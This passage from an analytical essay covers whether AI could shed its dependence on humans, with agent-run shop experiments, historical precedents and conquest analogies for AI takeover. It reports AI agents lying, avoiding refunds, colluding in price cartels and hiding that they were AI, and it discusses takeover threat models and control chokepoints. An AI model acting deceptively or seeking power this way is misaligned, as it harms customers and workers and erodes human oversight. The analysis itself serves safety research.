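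It would also help to know whether companies keep selling AI systems that tell customers unwelcome truths. Davidson thinks gradual problems can wait, since people will understand them better as they appear and will have AI to help. This is reasonable if the warnings are clear. But if Christiano is right that people may never agree something has gone wrong, waiting for clearer evidence could leave them no time to act on it.

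### How leverage would drain away

On this view, AI's need for people shrinks, and ordinary people may lose their leverage long before AI is self-sufficient. In the other accounts of the dependent phase, people have leverage as long as AI needs something from them. Cotra's measure *p* is the share of output that a sector would lose without its people, which is also roughly the largest share that a strike could stop. When *p* falls to 10 percent, a strike that could once have stopped all production can stop only about a tenth of it.

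People would lose bargaining power unevenly. If Lee is right that a few tasks stay hard to automate, *p* could remain near 100 percent while the number of workers falls. The last technicians in a chip plant might then have more bargaining power than ever, while millions of former office workers had none. One commenter on Davidson's post noted that even terrible governments have mostly not killed a large fraction of their citizens, and thought this was because the governments needed them. People who are no longer needed would lose that protection whether AI systems or other people were in charge.

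Chokepoints such as banks and cloud providers would still exist, but they would be automating too. They can refuse a customer only if someone there notices a problem and is willing to lose the sale. In the third version of Critch's story, transactions become too fast for human bankers, so automated companies move to automated banks. Governments demand more detailed reports, but some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and those countries' economies boom. Stricter countries then have to follow or fall behind.

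Software can examine far more payments than a bank's human staff could, so automation need not make the bank careless. But someone has to decide what the software looks for and act on its warnings. A supplier would also have to turn away its best customers with no grounds to accuse any of them of wrongdoing, and its competitors would gladly serve them.

Critch therefore suggests reducing competitive pressure across whole industries, as well as making individual AI systems safer. Millidge would use regulation to require human oversight and prevent AI systems from supporting themselves. Both proposals need governments that still answer to people, so they would be easier to adopt while people still had some influence through their wages and taxes. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* similarly argues that tax authorities need companies to report their AI revenue and cloud payments before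 the profits become hard to find.

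## How well AI systems already trade, hire and manage

All four views of the dependent phase assume that an AI could buy, sell and hire through human markets. Since 2025 a few companies have tested this by letting AI agents run small businesses. These agents are systems that can send emails, place orders and spend money. Most of the evidence comes from Andon Labs, a start-up that gives agents real money and documents what happens.

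### From vending machines to a shop

Andon Labs began with Vending-Bench, a 2025 simulation in which a language model runs a vending machine. The model has to find suppliers, set prices and stay profitable over thousands of steps. *Autonomous Organizations*, an interview with the company's founders on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, describes poor early results. Models could handle individual tasks but failed to keep track of the business as a whole. When profits fell, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly concluded that a cybercrime had occurred and emailed the FBI.

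In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month under the name Claudius. It started with $1,000 and ended with less than $800, according to Gadget Review's *Claude AI Tried Running a Shop and Failed Spectacularly*. Staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss, and at one point it claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. Anthropic wrote that it "would not hire Claudius", though the company saw clear ways to fix most of the failures.

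By August 2025 Andon Labs had put seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms. AI agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers, and Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says its staff would restock a machine or help with an order for a fee. The second phase of Project Vend used a newer model and better inventory tools, and added sites in New York and London. Revenue improved and the loss-making weeks largely disappeared, as The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* recounts, but Anthropic still found the agent worryingly naive about contracts, security threats and impostors. When Andon Labs set up a machine for the Wall Street Journal, reporters persuaded the agent to give away its entire stock. An AI that is this easy to persuade would have trouble building up resources.

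More recent models have also shown the opposite fault. In a 2026 interview with the podcast Latent Space, the founders discussed how Claude lied, avoided paying refunds and joined price cartels in Vending-Bench Arena, a competitive version of the simulation. This is weak evidence about how a model would run a real shop, because a model that suspects it is in a simulation may behave differently with real customers. The interview also covers Bengt, an agent in Andon Labs' own office, which used its budget to buy people things on Amazon in exchange for data to train face recognition.

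By 2026 Andon Labs had decided that running vending machines was "too easy" for the best models, so it rented a shop instead. The phrase comes from a company post quoted in FeedBagel's *Andon Labs Gives AI Control of San Francisco Retail Store*.

### Andon Market

Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district. It gave an AI agent called Luna a $100,000 budget, a company credit card and internet access, and told it to set up and run a profitable shop there. Luna designed the brand, chose a stock of candles, games, prints and books, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. It runs the shop through security cameras, email and a phone line.

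Luna has run on more than one version of Claude. The Next Web names Claude Sonnet 4.6, while The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), covering the same events in August, names the more powerful Claude Opus 4.8. A photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026) shows that by December a screen in the shop listed the model as Claude Fable 5.2. Older models than the current one therefore made most of the published mistakes.

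The shop opened on April 1. Less than two weeks later, Luna said it could turn a profit within three months. The founders told KTVU (*New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*) that this was unlikely, and they were right. The balance was $61,186 in mid-August, according to LobsterBlog's *The Leniency Was the Leash* (2026), a newsletter that discusses TIME's reporting on the shop. In September, an SFGate reporter quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) put it at $60,000. A KQED photograph from December shows $26,247.21 on Luna's screen, but the figure is unlabeled and may not be the balance.

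The balance fell by almost $39,000 in five months, or about $7,800 a month. At that rate the money would run out two years before the lease ends. But some of the spending must have gone on fitting out and stocking the shop, and the balance seems to have fallen much more slowly between August and September. There is also no similar shop with a human manager to compare it with, and many new shops lose money in their first year.

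SFGate's reporter found that the shop's revenue was far below what it spent running Luna on AI tokens, the units of text by which developers charge for their models. Luna could not have paid for the computing it was already using, whereas the AIs in Karnofsky's scenario rent more and more servers out of their own earnings. But an AI that needed money would be unlikely to choose a gift shop, which has to pay for rent, wages and stock. Karnofsky's AIs would earn their money entirely on computers, and Luna's losses are little evidence that they would fail at that.

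### Suppliers and customers

Luna described the first 13 days in a post called *On Running a Real Business*. It wrote that revenue was growing, and that it had made deals with local artists to sell their work on consignment and had started a book club. It also reported that some suppliers had stopped answering, its software tools kept breaking, and its figures for what the goods had cost did not fit the prices it wanted to charge.

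Luna also ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put the 999 spares out on the shop floor. It chose a painter based in Afghanistan for the storefront, apparently because it had trouble with the location menu on the review site Yelp. It could not reproduce its own logo, so the moon face on the merchandise differed slightly from the one on the mural.

Customers have to order by talking to Luna on a telephone. When SFGate's reporter asked for an Olipop, a brand of soda, Luna replied that the shop did not sell lollipops. Two clinicians from Beth Israel Deaconess, a hospital in Boston, visited in June when Luna was offline, and nobody had authorised the employee in the shop to accept cash or a card. They then spent about two weeks trying to buy two mugs by email, with failed payment links and contradictory instructions, and the mugs arrived broken.

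On the day of that visit, losing the AI stopped sales completely, so by Cotra's measure of what a business would lose without its machines, Andon Market seems to depend on Luna for everything. That dependence came from a rule Andon Labs had made. The employee was able to sell a mug, and SFGate's reporter thought buying the soda from the clerk would have been faster. The shop's dependence on its clerks is harder to remove, since Luna has no other way to do the physical work. Larger organisations might also come to a halt without their AI long before it was better than their staff, because they had stopped letting the staff decide.

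### Hiring people and telling them what to do

Luna advertised jobs on the recruitment site Indeed and interviewed applicants by phone. It offered some applicants jobs after a single call of 5 to 15 minutes. It turned down computer science students who had applied out of curiosity, because they had no retail experience.

Luna did not always disclose that it was an AI unless an applicant asked. It said that being run by an AI was "not something I'd lead with in a job listing", because it might put good candidates off. One man it hired told Moneywise that he had been wary because of AI recruitment scams, but left the interview impressed and "a little jarred". An AI offering ordinary work at ordinary pay may not need to deceive or threaten anyone to find staff, although these workers also had the reassurance of a human employer. Andon Labs formally employs them, with guaranteed wages and full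 legal protection (Fortune, 2026).

Luna's staff seem to find it an undemanding boss. In Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai*, one of them called the work "the easiest job I've ever had" and Luna "a damn near non-entity". Another, Felix, told IEEE Spectrum that it was almost as if he ran the store and the AI had a checklist. Luna tracks deliveries and writes to suppliers, while the clerks do the physical work. Felix called Luna a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility about time off, but he sometimes ignores its instructions to check something in the back because he does not want to leave the shop floor unattended. Luna has also repeatedly mistaken an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asked him to pick it up.

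Andon Labs' café in Stockholm has had similar trouble. Its AI agent, Mona, ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook them, Mona suggested a high-speed oven, and the staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. Willison (2026) reports in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* that Mona also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas began displaying its odder purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf.

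Both businesses kept going despite these mistakes, partly because the staff knew when an instruction made no sense. An AI that relied on workers who simply obeyed would need a much better understanding of their physical surroundings.

### The dismissal

In August, Andon Labs announced that Luna, an AI manager, had decided to dismiss an employee, which the company believed no AI manager had done before. *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026), published in TIME, presented the case as an early glimpse of what having an AI boss might be like. The details make Luna look forgetful and easily led.

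Luna had written an employee handbook that said three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal written warning, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal. Luna then lost track of the handbook. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts, and SFGate reported that they had also left their post and charged snacks to the store's card. According to The Next Web, Luna spent months giving this employee warnings and arranging extra training. LobsterBlog, however, reported that Luna answered "no worries" to all 27 late arrivals among the staff.

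Eventually a staff member at Andon Labs asked Luna to do "a deep memory search" for its own guidelines and to consider whether the employee was "really the right fit". Luna first recommended a formal warning. The staff member replied that there had already been warnings, and after further prompting Luna agreed to dismissal, as Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* reports. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

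A manager who asks whether someone is really the right fit has usually already decided that they aren't, so the episode is better evidence that Luna would go along with a dismissal than that it could spot a problem and deal with it alone. Andon Labs described the dismissal as "admittedly one where we had to remind her to act". It also replayed the scenario with other models and said that the most advanced ones made the same decision, while weaker ones hesitated more. If the replays included the same reminders, they tested the models' willingness to dismiss someone but not whether the models would have noticed the lateness.

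Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said that a human manager would have acted much sooner, and that the experiment did not show an AI being more ruthless than a person. He was more concerned about later models, which he said developers were increasingly training "to be more ruthless and follow goals". The price cartels in Vending-Bench Arena lend some support to that concern.

Memory may be easier to fix than judgement about what to look for and when. Luna had written the lost handbook itself and could find it again when told to look, so better software for storing and retrieving notes might have been enough. Luna also lost the staff rota the day after opening and had to email every employee to ask whether someone could come in.

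### Acting with someone else's name and money

Consumers can now give an AI some of the same powers on a smaller scale. OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases through whatever accounts a user connects. By December 2026, OpenAI had opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month, Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. Mark Zuckerberg said in October that Muse, Meta's rival agent, had more than 10 million users in the United States and Canada within a month and a half, CNA reported in *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*. The number of users is a poor guide to how much the agents buy, or how often a person approves the purchase first.

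Agents can also look for workers on RentAHuman, a website where they post paid tasks. Sign-ups are a poor measure of that market too, because someone can register and never get a job. A person or company may also have told an agent to post a task. Better measures would be how many tasks people completed for pay and how many of those an AI came up with by itself.

Every purchase and job at Andon Market also depends on a person or company. Andon Labs signed the lease, supplied the card and employs the staff, and SFGate's reporter wrote that people still had to "rubber stamp" Luna's decisions. The experiments therefore test how well an AI does business with a willing sponsor, not whether it could open an account, rent a building or keep its staff without one. The law on whether an AI can own property or sign contracts would make that harder still.

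A sponsor also affects how well the AI appears to do. Landlords and job applicants were dealing with a real company they could hold responsible, and someone there reminded Luna of its own rules when it forgot them. An AI operating in secret would have neither advantage. It might do better in one respect, since reporters and curious visitors would not come in to see what they could get it to do.

An AI may not have difficulty finding a sponsor whose accounts it can act through. In September Andon Labs opened a waiting list for Pion, a platform on which people can hand a whole business over to agents with access to email, a phone, a browser and banking. Millions of people have already set up personal agents. The AI might only have to be useful to its sponsor, and it could keep using the accounts until the sponsor noticed something wrong and cut it off.

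## What past transitions show about borrowed industry and borrowed power

Businesses, governments and armies have often started by relying on other people's factories, experts or soldiers. Some later developed their own and stopped needing the suppliers who could once have cut them off. The table compares seven such cases.

| Newcomer | What it borrowed | For how long | Who could have refused | Did they? |
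|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watt's steam engine | Accurately bored cylinders | About 20 years | John Wilkinson, an ironmaster | Yes, in 1795, after a family quarrel |
| Electric motors in US factories | Buildings, drive shafts and steam power | About 40 years | Factory owners | Many put off rebuilding |
| US bomber production in the Second World War | Car makers' managers, workers and methods | About 4 years | The car makers | They resisted until the government stopped car production |
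| Meiji Japan | Foreign engineers, teachers and officers | 10 to 30 years, longer for some machinery | Western governments and firms | Rarely |
| The Soviet Union | Factory designs, machines and training | About 3 years from its main architect | Western governments and firms | Rarely |
| The East India Company in Bengal | Trading rights, credit and soldiers | Over a century | Bengal's rulers, bankers and soldiers | Two rulers did and lost; many soldiers did in 1857 |
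| Cortés in Mexico | Local armies and an emperor's authority | At least 2 years | Local rulers | Some fought him, others joined him |

### Watt's engine and Wilkinson's boring mill

James Watt, a Scottish instrument maker, patented a steam engine in 1769 that needed far less coal than earlier ones. For several years he could not get a good enough cylinder. Ironworks could bore one to an even width, but the hole curved slightly along its length, so the piston jammed.

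Wilkinson, who made cannon as well as pipes and cylinders, solved the problem around 1775. Soldon's *John Wilkinson* (2022) describes a single machine for cannon and cylinders, in which the casting turned around a fixed bar. *Early Boring Mills*, on the British industrial history site Grace's Guide, describes a separate mill for cylinders. A large bar turned on bearings inside the cylinder, and a cutting head slid along it, so the hole came out as straight as the bar. On either account, Watt's engine relied on skills that Wilkinson had developed partly for making guns.

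Watt and his business partner, Matthew Boulton, insisted on Wilkinson's cylinders even though he charged more than other suppliers. They bought tubes, piston rods and boilers from other firms, and customers found the heaviest parts locally, according to *Boulton and Watt* in Grace's Guide. The partners supplied the design, valves and supervision. In return they took a third of what each customer saved on fuel, so for 20 years they had little reason to own a foundry.

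Wilkinson had little reason to refuse Boulton and Watt. He was also their customer, and used one of their first engines to blow air into his furnace at Broseley. His monopoly on accurate boring lasted until 1780, when two rival ironworks began to offer it. He stopped supplying Boulton and Watt in 1795, when he fell out with his brother William over profits, closed his Bersham works and cancelled their outstanding orders.

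By then Boulton and Watt were able to replace John Wilkinson. Their patent would expire in 1800, and they were already worried about competition. They built the Soho Foundry to make complete engines and, Soldon recounts, hired away Wilkinson's head man, Abraham Storey, to run it. Wilkinson's brother William took their side and gave them John's new furnace design.

Even with this help, Boulton and Watt took nearly three years to get their own large boring mill working properly. It vibrated when they first tried it in December 1796. Their engineers replaced gears with a worm drive and then with belts, ordered a thicker bar and installed a separate engine. The mill went into regular service in October 1799, and its first job, a cylinder 64 inches across, took 27.5 days. The firm had money, drawings and experienced staff, so most of the delay must have come from finding and fixing faults in the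 machine itself. An AI that copied a chip plant would face the same kind of work on far more complicated equipment.

Boulton and Watt had a hold over Wilkinson too. He had secretly built and sold at least eight engines that infringed their patent, and when William told them, he agreed to pay in full. (Soldon writes that he settled to avoid a lawsuit, but according to Grace's Guide's *John Wilkinson*, the partners sued him.) They could enforce their claim because courts would back it, whereas Wilkinson's hold over them lasted only until someone else could do his job.

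### Electric motors in factories designed for steam

A new technology can also depend on old buildings and equipment. Before electricity, one large steam engine or water wheel powered a factory. It turned iron shafts that ran along each ceiling, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines, which had to stand in rows beneath the shafts. If the engine broke down, the whole factory could stop.

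American manufacturers probably first used electric motors to drive machinery in 1883. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, found that motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the power capacity for driving machinery in 1899. Their share reached 25 percent in 1909 and 78 percent in 1929. Atack and Bateman's horsepower series, *Power in manufacturing-horsepower of equipment*, gives about 82 percent for 1929 but otherwise agrees closely with Devine's figures. In their series, motor capacity grew 71-fold between 1899 and 1929, doubling about every five years. In Binder's models of an automated economy, all of industry doubles in about one year.

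Many early electric motors replaced the steam engine at the end of the old shaft. A single motor in a textile mill might drive over a thousand looms through the same belts as before. Manufacturers then divided their machines into groups, each with a shorter shaft and its own motor, and finally put a motor on every machine. This last arrangement saved energy, but energy was usually only 0.5 to 3 percent of the cost of production. The larger gain came from arranging machines in the order of the work and running cranes overhead. Manufacturers who did this often reported 20 to 30 percent more output from the same floor space, machines and workers.

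The economic historian Paul David made the delay famous in his 1990 article *The Dynamo and the Computer*. He argued that electricity did little for measured productivity until the 1920s, about 40 years after the first power stations, because owners had to redesign their factories to benefit and did not want to scrap buildings that still worked. This fits Devine's figures, which show output per hour of work in manufacturing growing 1.3 percent a year before 1919 and 3.1 percent a year after. Some old plants kept turning their shafts with electric motors until the 1960s.

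This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that organisations take decades to adapt to a new technology. It is weaker evidence about an AI that builds its own factories. In 1897, the Keating Wheel Company designed a plant around electric power, with six wings that would have been hard to power from a central steam engine. An AI starting on empty land could do the same, but one that needed existing owners to rebuild would have to wait for them. David himself warned in *Computer and Dynamo* against taking the comparison between computers and electricity too literally.

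Electrification also increased the demand for steam at first. In 1899 steam engines made up less than a tenth of the generating capacity that manufacturers owned, and by 1909 they made up 71 percent. The total horsepower of steam engines and other prime movers in factories roughly doubled between 1899 and 1919, even as electric motors took over driving the machines. Anyone who judged by orders for steam engines would have thought the old technology was secure, and rising demand for human workers during an AI boom could be just as misleading.

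### Car makers and bombers

The American car industry's conversion in the Second World War is the usual example of how fast industry can change under pressure. The United States made about 19,000 military aircraft in 1941 and 96,000 in 1944. Car makers contributed engines, parts and some complete aircraft.

The car makers were slow to offer their factories for war production. In December 1940 the union leader Walter Reuther proposed using spare capacity in car plants to build 500 fighter planes a day. The companies answered that most of their tools were unsuitable, and went on making cars through 1941, when sales were good. The government ended civilian car production in February 1942, after the attack on Pearl Harbor. The companies had resisted because they wanted to protect a profitable business, not because they feared what they were helping to build, and they complied once the government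 ordered them to.

Ford built its best-known aircraft factory, Willow Run in Michigan, from scratch rather than converting a car plant. Construction began in the spring of 1941. Consolidated Aircraft had already designed the B-24 bomber, but Ford's engineers had to redraw the plans for mass production. The factory produced its first complete bombers in the autumn of 1942, about a year and a half after construction began, and took about as long again to reach its target of roughly one an hour in 1944.

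*AI 2027* has companies convert car plants to make robots. This history makes that plausible, though it suggests that the conversion would involve new buildings and a slow period of fixing faults. The increase in aircraft production also depended on a government that could stop rival production, pay for factories and guarantee sales. An AI would need a government's support to get the same treatment. Aircraft factories also did not reproduce themselves. The country made more aircraft by making less of other things, so the fivefold rise is weak evidence of how fast a whole economy could grow.

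### Hiring foreign experts and sending them home

After the Meiji Restoration of 1868, Japan's new government hired foreigners to build railways, run workshops, train the armed forces and teach, and it planned from the start to replace them. At the peak in the mid-1870s it employed about 500 of them, on fixed contracts and very high salaries. The Scottish engineer Henry Dyer opened an engineering college in Tokyo in 1873, and its graduates took over much of the foreigners' work. By 1880 Japanese engineers had built a railway between Kyoto and Otsu, including a long tunnel, without foreign engineers in charge.

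Japan needed foreign machines for much longer than it needed most of its foreign teachers. In 1910 it ordered the battlecruiser *Kongō* from the British firm Vickers, then built three sister ships at home. An AI might similarly learn to run a chip plant years before it could make the lithography machines inside it.

Western governments could have made this harder, and they did hold Japan to treaties that limited its tariffs. But British officers trained Japan's navy, while French and later German officers trained its army, so a country that withdrew its experts would mostly have lost influence to a rival.

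The Soviet Union borrowed on a larger scale. It had already learned that its industry needed experts. Industry collapsed after the revolution, and American Heritage's *How America Helped Build Soviet Machine* credits the recovery partly to the decision to give managers and engineers their old jobs back. The first five-year plan, which began in 1928, called for new factories faster than Soviet architects could design them.

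In May 1929 the Soviet government hired Albert Kahn, the Detroit architect who had designed Henry Ford's factories, to design a tractor plant at Stalingrad. Kahn kept the rights to his drawings, as American architects usually did. Crawford's *Soviet Planning Praxis* describes a second agreement, made at the end of the year, under which Kahn's firm would direct the design of all Soviet industrial projects for two years and every standard layout and detailed drawing would become Soviet property. The Wall Street crash had come only two months earlier, and Kahn could not count on work at home.

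Nineteen days later, the builders started a second tractor plant, at Kharkiv, using the Stalingrad design. But imported steel cost too much and Soviet mills could not make the same sections, so engineers redesigned much of the plant in reinforced concrete. In Moscow, the 25 people Kahn sent found only one blueprint machine and needed six months to compile a technical dictionary, according to Time's *Industry's Architect*.

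Kahn's staff left in 1932. His office's records list 531 completed factories (Time gives 521) and more than 4,000 Soviet technicians trained. Crawford thinks Soviet architects probably based thousands more buildings on Kahn's designs after he had gone. Kahn had sold the drawings, his firm's main source of leverage, along with its labour.

In *The Effect of Western Technology on Soviet Industrial Development*, Markevich and Santavirta (2025) use the accounts of individual firms to test whether borrowed knowledge lasted, which counts of factories do not show. Between 1931 and 1933 the Soviet government recruited more than 5,000 North Americans of Finnish descent to Karelia, a region on the Finnish border, mostly to improve its timber industry. The neighbouring Northern Region also processed timber but received none of them. Output per worker had been flat in both regions before the recruits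 came. Afterwards it rose by about 60 percent more in the enterprises that received them.

The gain lasted until at least 1938, when the data end. By then many of the foreigners had gone home, and others had fallen victim to Stalin's purges. The gain was larger where local people had more education and where they shared a language with the newcomers. Markevich and Santavirta cannot separate the effect of training from that of new equipment, and they found no comparable effect on Karelia's economy as a whole. Still, this is good evidence that people who work beside experts for a few years can learn enough to do without them, at least in sawmills. It supports Cotra's reply to Lee that an AI could learn the tacit knowledge of chip workers while they were still there, although making chips is much harder than processing timber.

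### Why the contractors kept selling

American firms sold the Soviet Union about $250 million of technical assistance between 1928 and 1934, equal to 1.2 percent of Soviet output in 1928. The Soviet government clearly valued it at far more than that. Markevich and Santavirta estimate that the Karelian programme would have been worthwhile even if its foreign workers had been paid almost four times as much. Yet the firms bargained as ordinary contractors, and the Depression made them more eager to sell.

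Each firm's choice made sense from its own point of view. Suppose a supplier earns a profit π from a sale, and would lose *L* if the buyer grew into a dangerous rival. Let *q* be the chance that this one supplier's refusal would prevent that. Refusing pays only if

*qL* > π.

Even if the loss would be 100 times the profit, the supplier should sell unless its refusal has more than a 1 percent chance of preventing the loss. A firm with several competent competitors can reasonably estimate a lower chance than that. Kahn was the most experienced factory architect in America, but the country had others, and German firms were also selling to the Soviet Union.

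A government can raise *q* by stopping all its firms' sales at once, as the United States now tries to do with exports of advanced chips. Britain used a related kind of pressure in 1933. When Soviet police arrested engineers from the British company Metropolitan-Vickers and a court imprisoned two of them, Britain banned most imports from the Soviet Union, which needed the money to pay for foreign machinery. The two men were free within about three months, and Britain lifted the ban. The pressure worked, but Britain only wanted the two prisoners back. Trying to stop Soviet industry from growing would have meant giving up the trade for good.

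The foreign firms also had weak protection once they had delivered. In the 1920s the Soviet government let Western companies operate factories and mines under concessions. After 1928 it ended these, sometimes illegally, and relied instead on contracts it could let expire. A supplier that expects to use its leverage later may have none left once the buyer holds the drawings and the machines.

### The East India Company in Bengal

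The English East India Company gained control of Bengal largely through institutions that already existed there. In 1717 the Mughal emperor granted it duty-free trade in the province for 3,000 rupees a year. The Company borrowed from Indian bankers, bought cloth through Indian agents and recruited Indian soldiers, known as sepoys.

In 1756 the nawab of Bengal, Siraj ud-Daulah, objected that the Company was fortifying Calcutta and abusing its trading privileges, and he captured the city. But he had alienated the Jagat Seths, the banking family that financed his government, and they joined a plot against him with the Company and one of his commanders, Mir Jafar. At Plassey in 1757, Robert Clive had about 3,000 men, roughly two thirds of them Indian, against an army of perhaps 50,000. Much of that army stood aside, and Mir Jafar became nawab.

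A later nawab, Mir Qasim, abolished internal duties for everyone because Indian merchants had to pay them and Company traders did not. The Company went to war with him and won. In 1765 the emperor, Shah Alam II, granted the Company the right to collect taxes in Bengal, Bihar and Orissa in return for 2.6 million rupees a year. The Company could now pay its soldiers and buy Indian goods with Indian taxes, and within a decade it had stopped paying the emperor.

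Siraj ud-Daulah and Mir Qasim had legal authority, a larger army and a good idea of what was happening. They lost because other people in Bengal expected to do better under the Company. Some of those people were wrong, including the Jagat Seth family. Mir Qasim had the family's leaders killed in 1763, and in the following decade the Company moved the treasury to Calcutta and no longer needed the family as government bankers.

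The Company needed Indian soldiers, clerks and farmers for as long as it ruled, but that did not make it treat them well. Famine struck Bengal in 1770. Two years later Warren Hastings, the Company's governor, reported that at least a third of the inhabitants had died but that the revenue for 1771 was higher than in 1768. A ruler can depend on a population's work and still let a large part of it die, so an AI's need for human workers would not guarantee their safety.

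In 1857 much of the Bengal army rebelled. Sepoys had the most direct kind of leverage, because they made up most of the Company's forces. The rebellion failed, partly because troops from other parts of India stayed loyal or joined the British side. It still ended the Company's rule, but the British government took over, so Indians did not get their country back. Of these cases, Bengal comes closest to the handover that Kulveit and colleagues describe, with old offices and titles surviving after power had moved. It differs in that the Company's officers also plotted and fought for what they got.

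### Kokotajlo's conquistadors

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, a 2020 AI Impacts post by Daniel Kokotajlo, uses faster conquests to challenge the common assumption that one group needs more power than the rest of the world combined to take it over. Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, argues that a small force can sometimes win with modest advantages in technology and cunning.

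Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. He took the Aztec emperor hostage and for a time ruled the capital through him. After the city revolted and drove the Spaniards out, he recruited local peoples who resented Aztec rule. By the final assault in 1521 he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, so his own men were around 1 percent of the army. Francisco Pizarro, who reached the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, also captured its emperor and gave orders through him. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, seized ports around the Indian Ocean.

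Kokotajlo concluded from this that an AI takeover might not look like humans fighting robots. People with AI advisers might defeat people without them, and by the end the advisers might be the real rulers, using the humans who obeyed them to control the rest. Cortés depended almost completely on his allies even as he was taking power from them, and he and his successors later broke their treaties with them.

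The main objection, which Matthew Barnett argued in the comments, is that the Spanish won mostly because of disease. Smallpox killed the Inca emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, which set off a civil war, and it spread through the Aztec capital before Cortés's final attack. If Barnett is right, the lesson for AI might be more about engineered pandemics than diplomacy.

Kokotajlo replied that disease did not help Afonso. He also argued that the conquerors would have been heavily outnumbered even after an epidemic, since a region 10,000 times the size of the invading force would still be 1,000 times larger after losing 90 percent of its strength. Barnett answered that a society that loses 90 percent of its people loses far more than 90 percent of its strength, because its chain of command breaks down. Kokotajlo thought the death toll at the time of the conquests was closer to half.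 He added a caveat that such conquests might require "times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew it after reading three long histories. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said his overall opinion had not changed.

Barnett's point about command is persuasive, especially for the Incas, but it does not explain why so many people fought for Cortés. Afonso is a weaker third case than Kokotajlo suggests. Barnett noted that Afonso mostly captured trading ports. Afonso also failed to take Aden in 1513 and secured Hormuz only in 1515, so he had not completed his plan by 1513, contrary to Kokotajlo's post.

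Kokotajlo also denied that he had selected only successes, arguing that the three conquests came from one small region within a few decades and that he saw few failures alongside them. But some expeditions did fail. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom the governor of Cuba had earlier sent to arrest Cortés, led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four of them reached Mexico. The conquests show that a small, dependent force can win, but we can't infer from them how often this happens.

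### Where the comparisons fail

The same selection bias affects every case in the table, because people remember Watt, Meiji Japan and the East India Company for having succeeded. Many inventors never found a supplier like Wilkinson, and many trading companies never ruled any territory. A list of successes will make borrowed industry look like a more reliable route to independence than it is, and suppliers look weaker than they were.

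Looking for cases where a supplier did refuse corrects this a little. In 1960 the Soviet Union, which had spent a decade helping China to industrialise, suddenly withdrew about 1,400 experts and cancelled its contracts. Chinese engineers had to abandon or redesign many projects, but they had already learned a great deal, and China tested an atomic bomb in 1964. The refusal came late, as Wilkinson's did, and in both cases the quarrel that caused it had little to do with a plan to keep the buyer dependent. An early refusal might have worked much better, but it would also have left less historical evidence.

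Steam engines and electric motors are poor analogies for an AI with aims of its own, because they could not lie to a supplier or look for another one, and people decided at every step whether to buy more of them. Their history is useful for judging how long a new technology relies on old equipment, but not how it would behave if somebody tried to cut off its supplies.

The human newcomers did have aims, but most also had things an AI would lack at first. Japan and the Soviet Union had territory, police and tax revenue, and could not easily be switched off. The East India Company had ships, a royal charter and eventually British troops. An AI running on rented servers would be more exposed than any of them, though it might learn much faster. Kahn's office had to train 4,000 technicians, and language barriers held back some sawmills in Karelia. An AI could learn a job once and copy that knowledge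 to every other machine, in any language, but it would still have to do the slower work of building equipment and getting it to run.

None of the human newcomers became self-sufficient in Cotra's sense. Japan replaced its foreign engineers with Japanese ones, and the East India Company replaced the nawab's tax collectors with its own, but neither could do without people. There is therefore no precedent for a newcomer that stops depending on humans altogether.

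## Chips, data centres and electricity as points of control

Wilkinson and Kahn each supplied something their customers badly needed, and neither used it to hold the customer back. Suppliers to the AI industry may be better placed to do so. Compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI systems, comes from machines that need a lot of space and electricity, and very few companies can make their chips. This makes compute a chokepoint, meaning an input that an AI needs, that few suppliers control and that is hard to replace.

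In *Weaponised interdependence*, the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) explain how governments came to use control over network hubs against one another. Payment and communication networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because it is most useful to connect where everyone else already has. Companies build the hubs to save money, and governments later use them for other purposes. A government with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, and can shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect.

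A government may be able to monitor a network's hub without being able to cut other countries off from it. SWIFT, a cooperative based near Brussels, was carrying payment messages for some 11,000 financial institutions by 2016. The United States and its allies can both monitor it and cut countries off from it, as long as they agree. American authorities can also get information from the internet companies on their territory, but Farrell and Newman found that they lacked the domestic institutions to make those companies shut out another country. A government therefore needs both a hub on its territory and laws that let it use the hub.

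### Five tests

The suppliers of physical inputs to AI differ in the same way. A power company can disconnect a data centre but knows little about the programs running there, while a cloud provider knows more and can act on it. Five tests help to compare them:

- Number of suppliers. A buyer whom the only seller refuses has nowhere else to go.
- Visibility. Someone has to notice a problem before anyone can act on it, so it matters how much a supplier can see of how customers use its product.
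- Difficulty of replacement. Buyers who fear a cut look for substitutes. Britain controlled most of the world's communications cables before the First World War, and Germany responded by developing wireless.
- Speed. Some cuts take effect in minutes and others only after years.
- Cost to everyone else. A supplier will hesitate to use a switch that also turns off other people's hospitals and banks.

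The table gives rough judgements for each link.

| Link | Suppliers | Visibility of use | Time to replace | Time for a cut to bite | Cost to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
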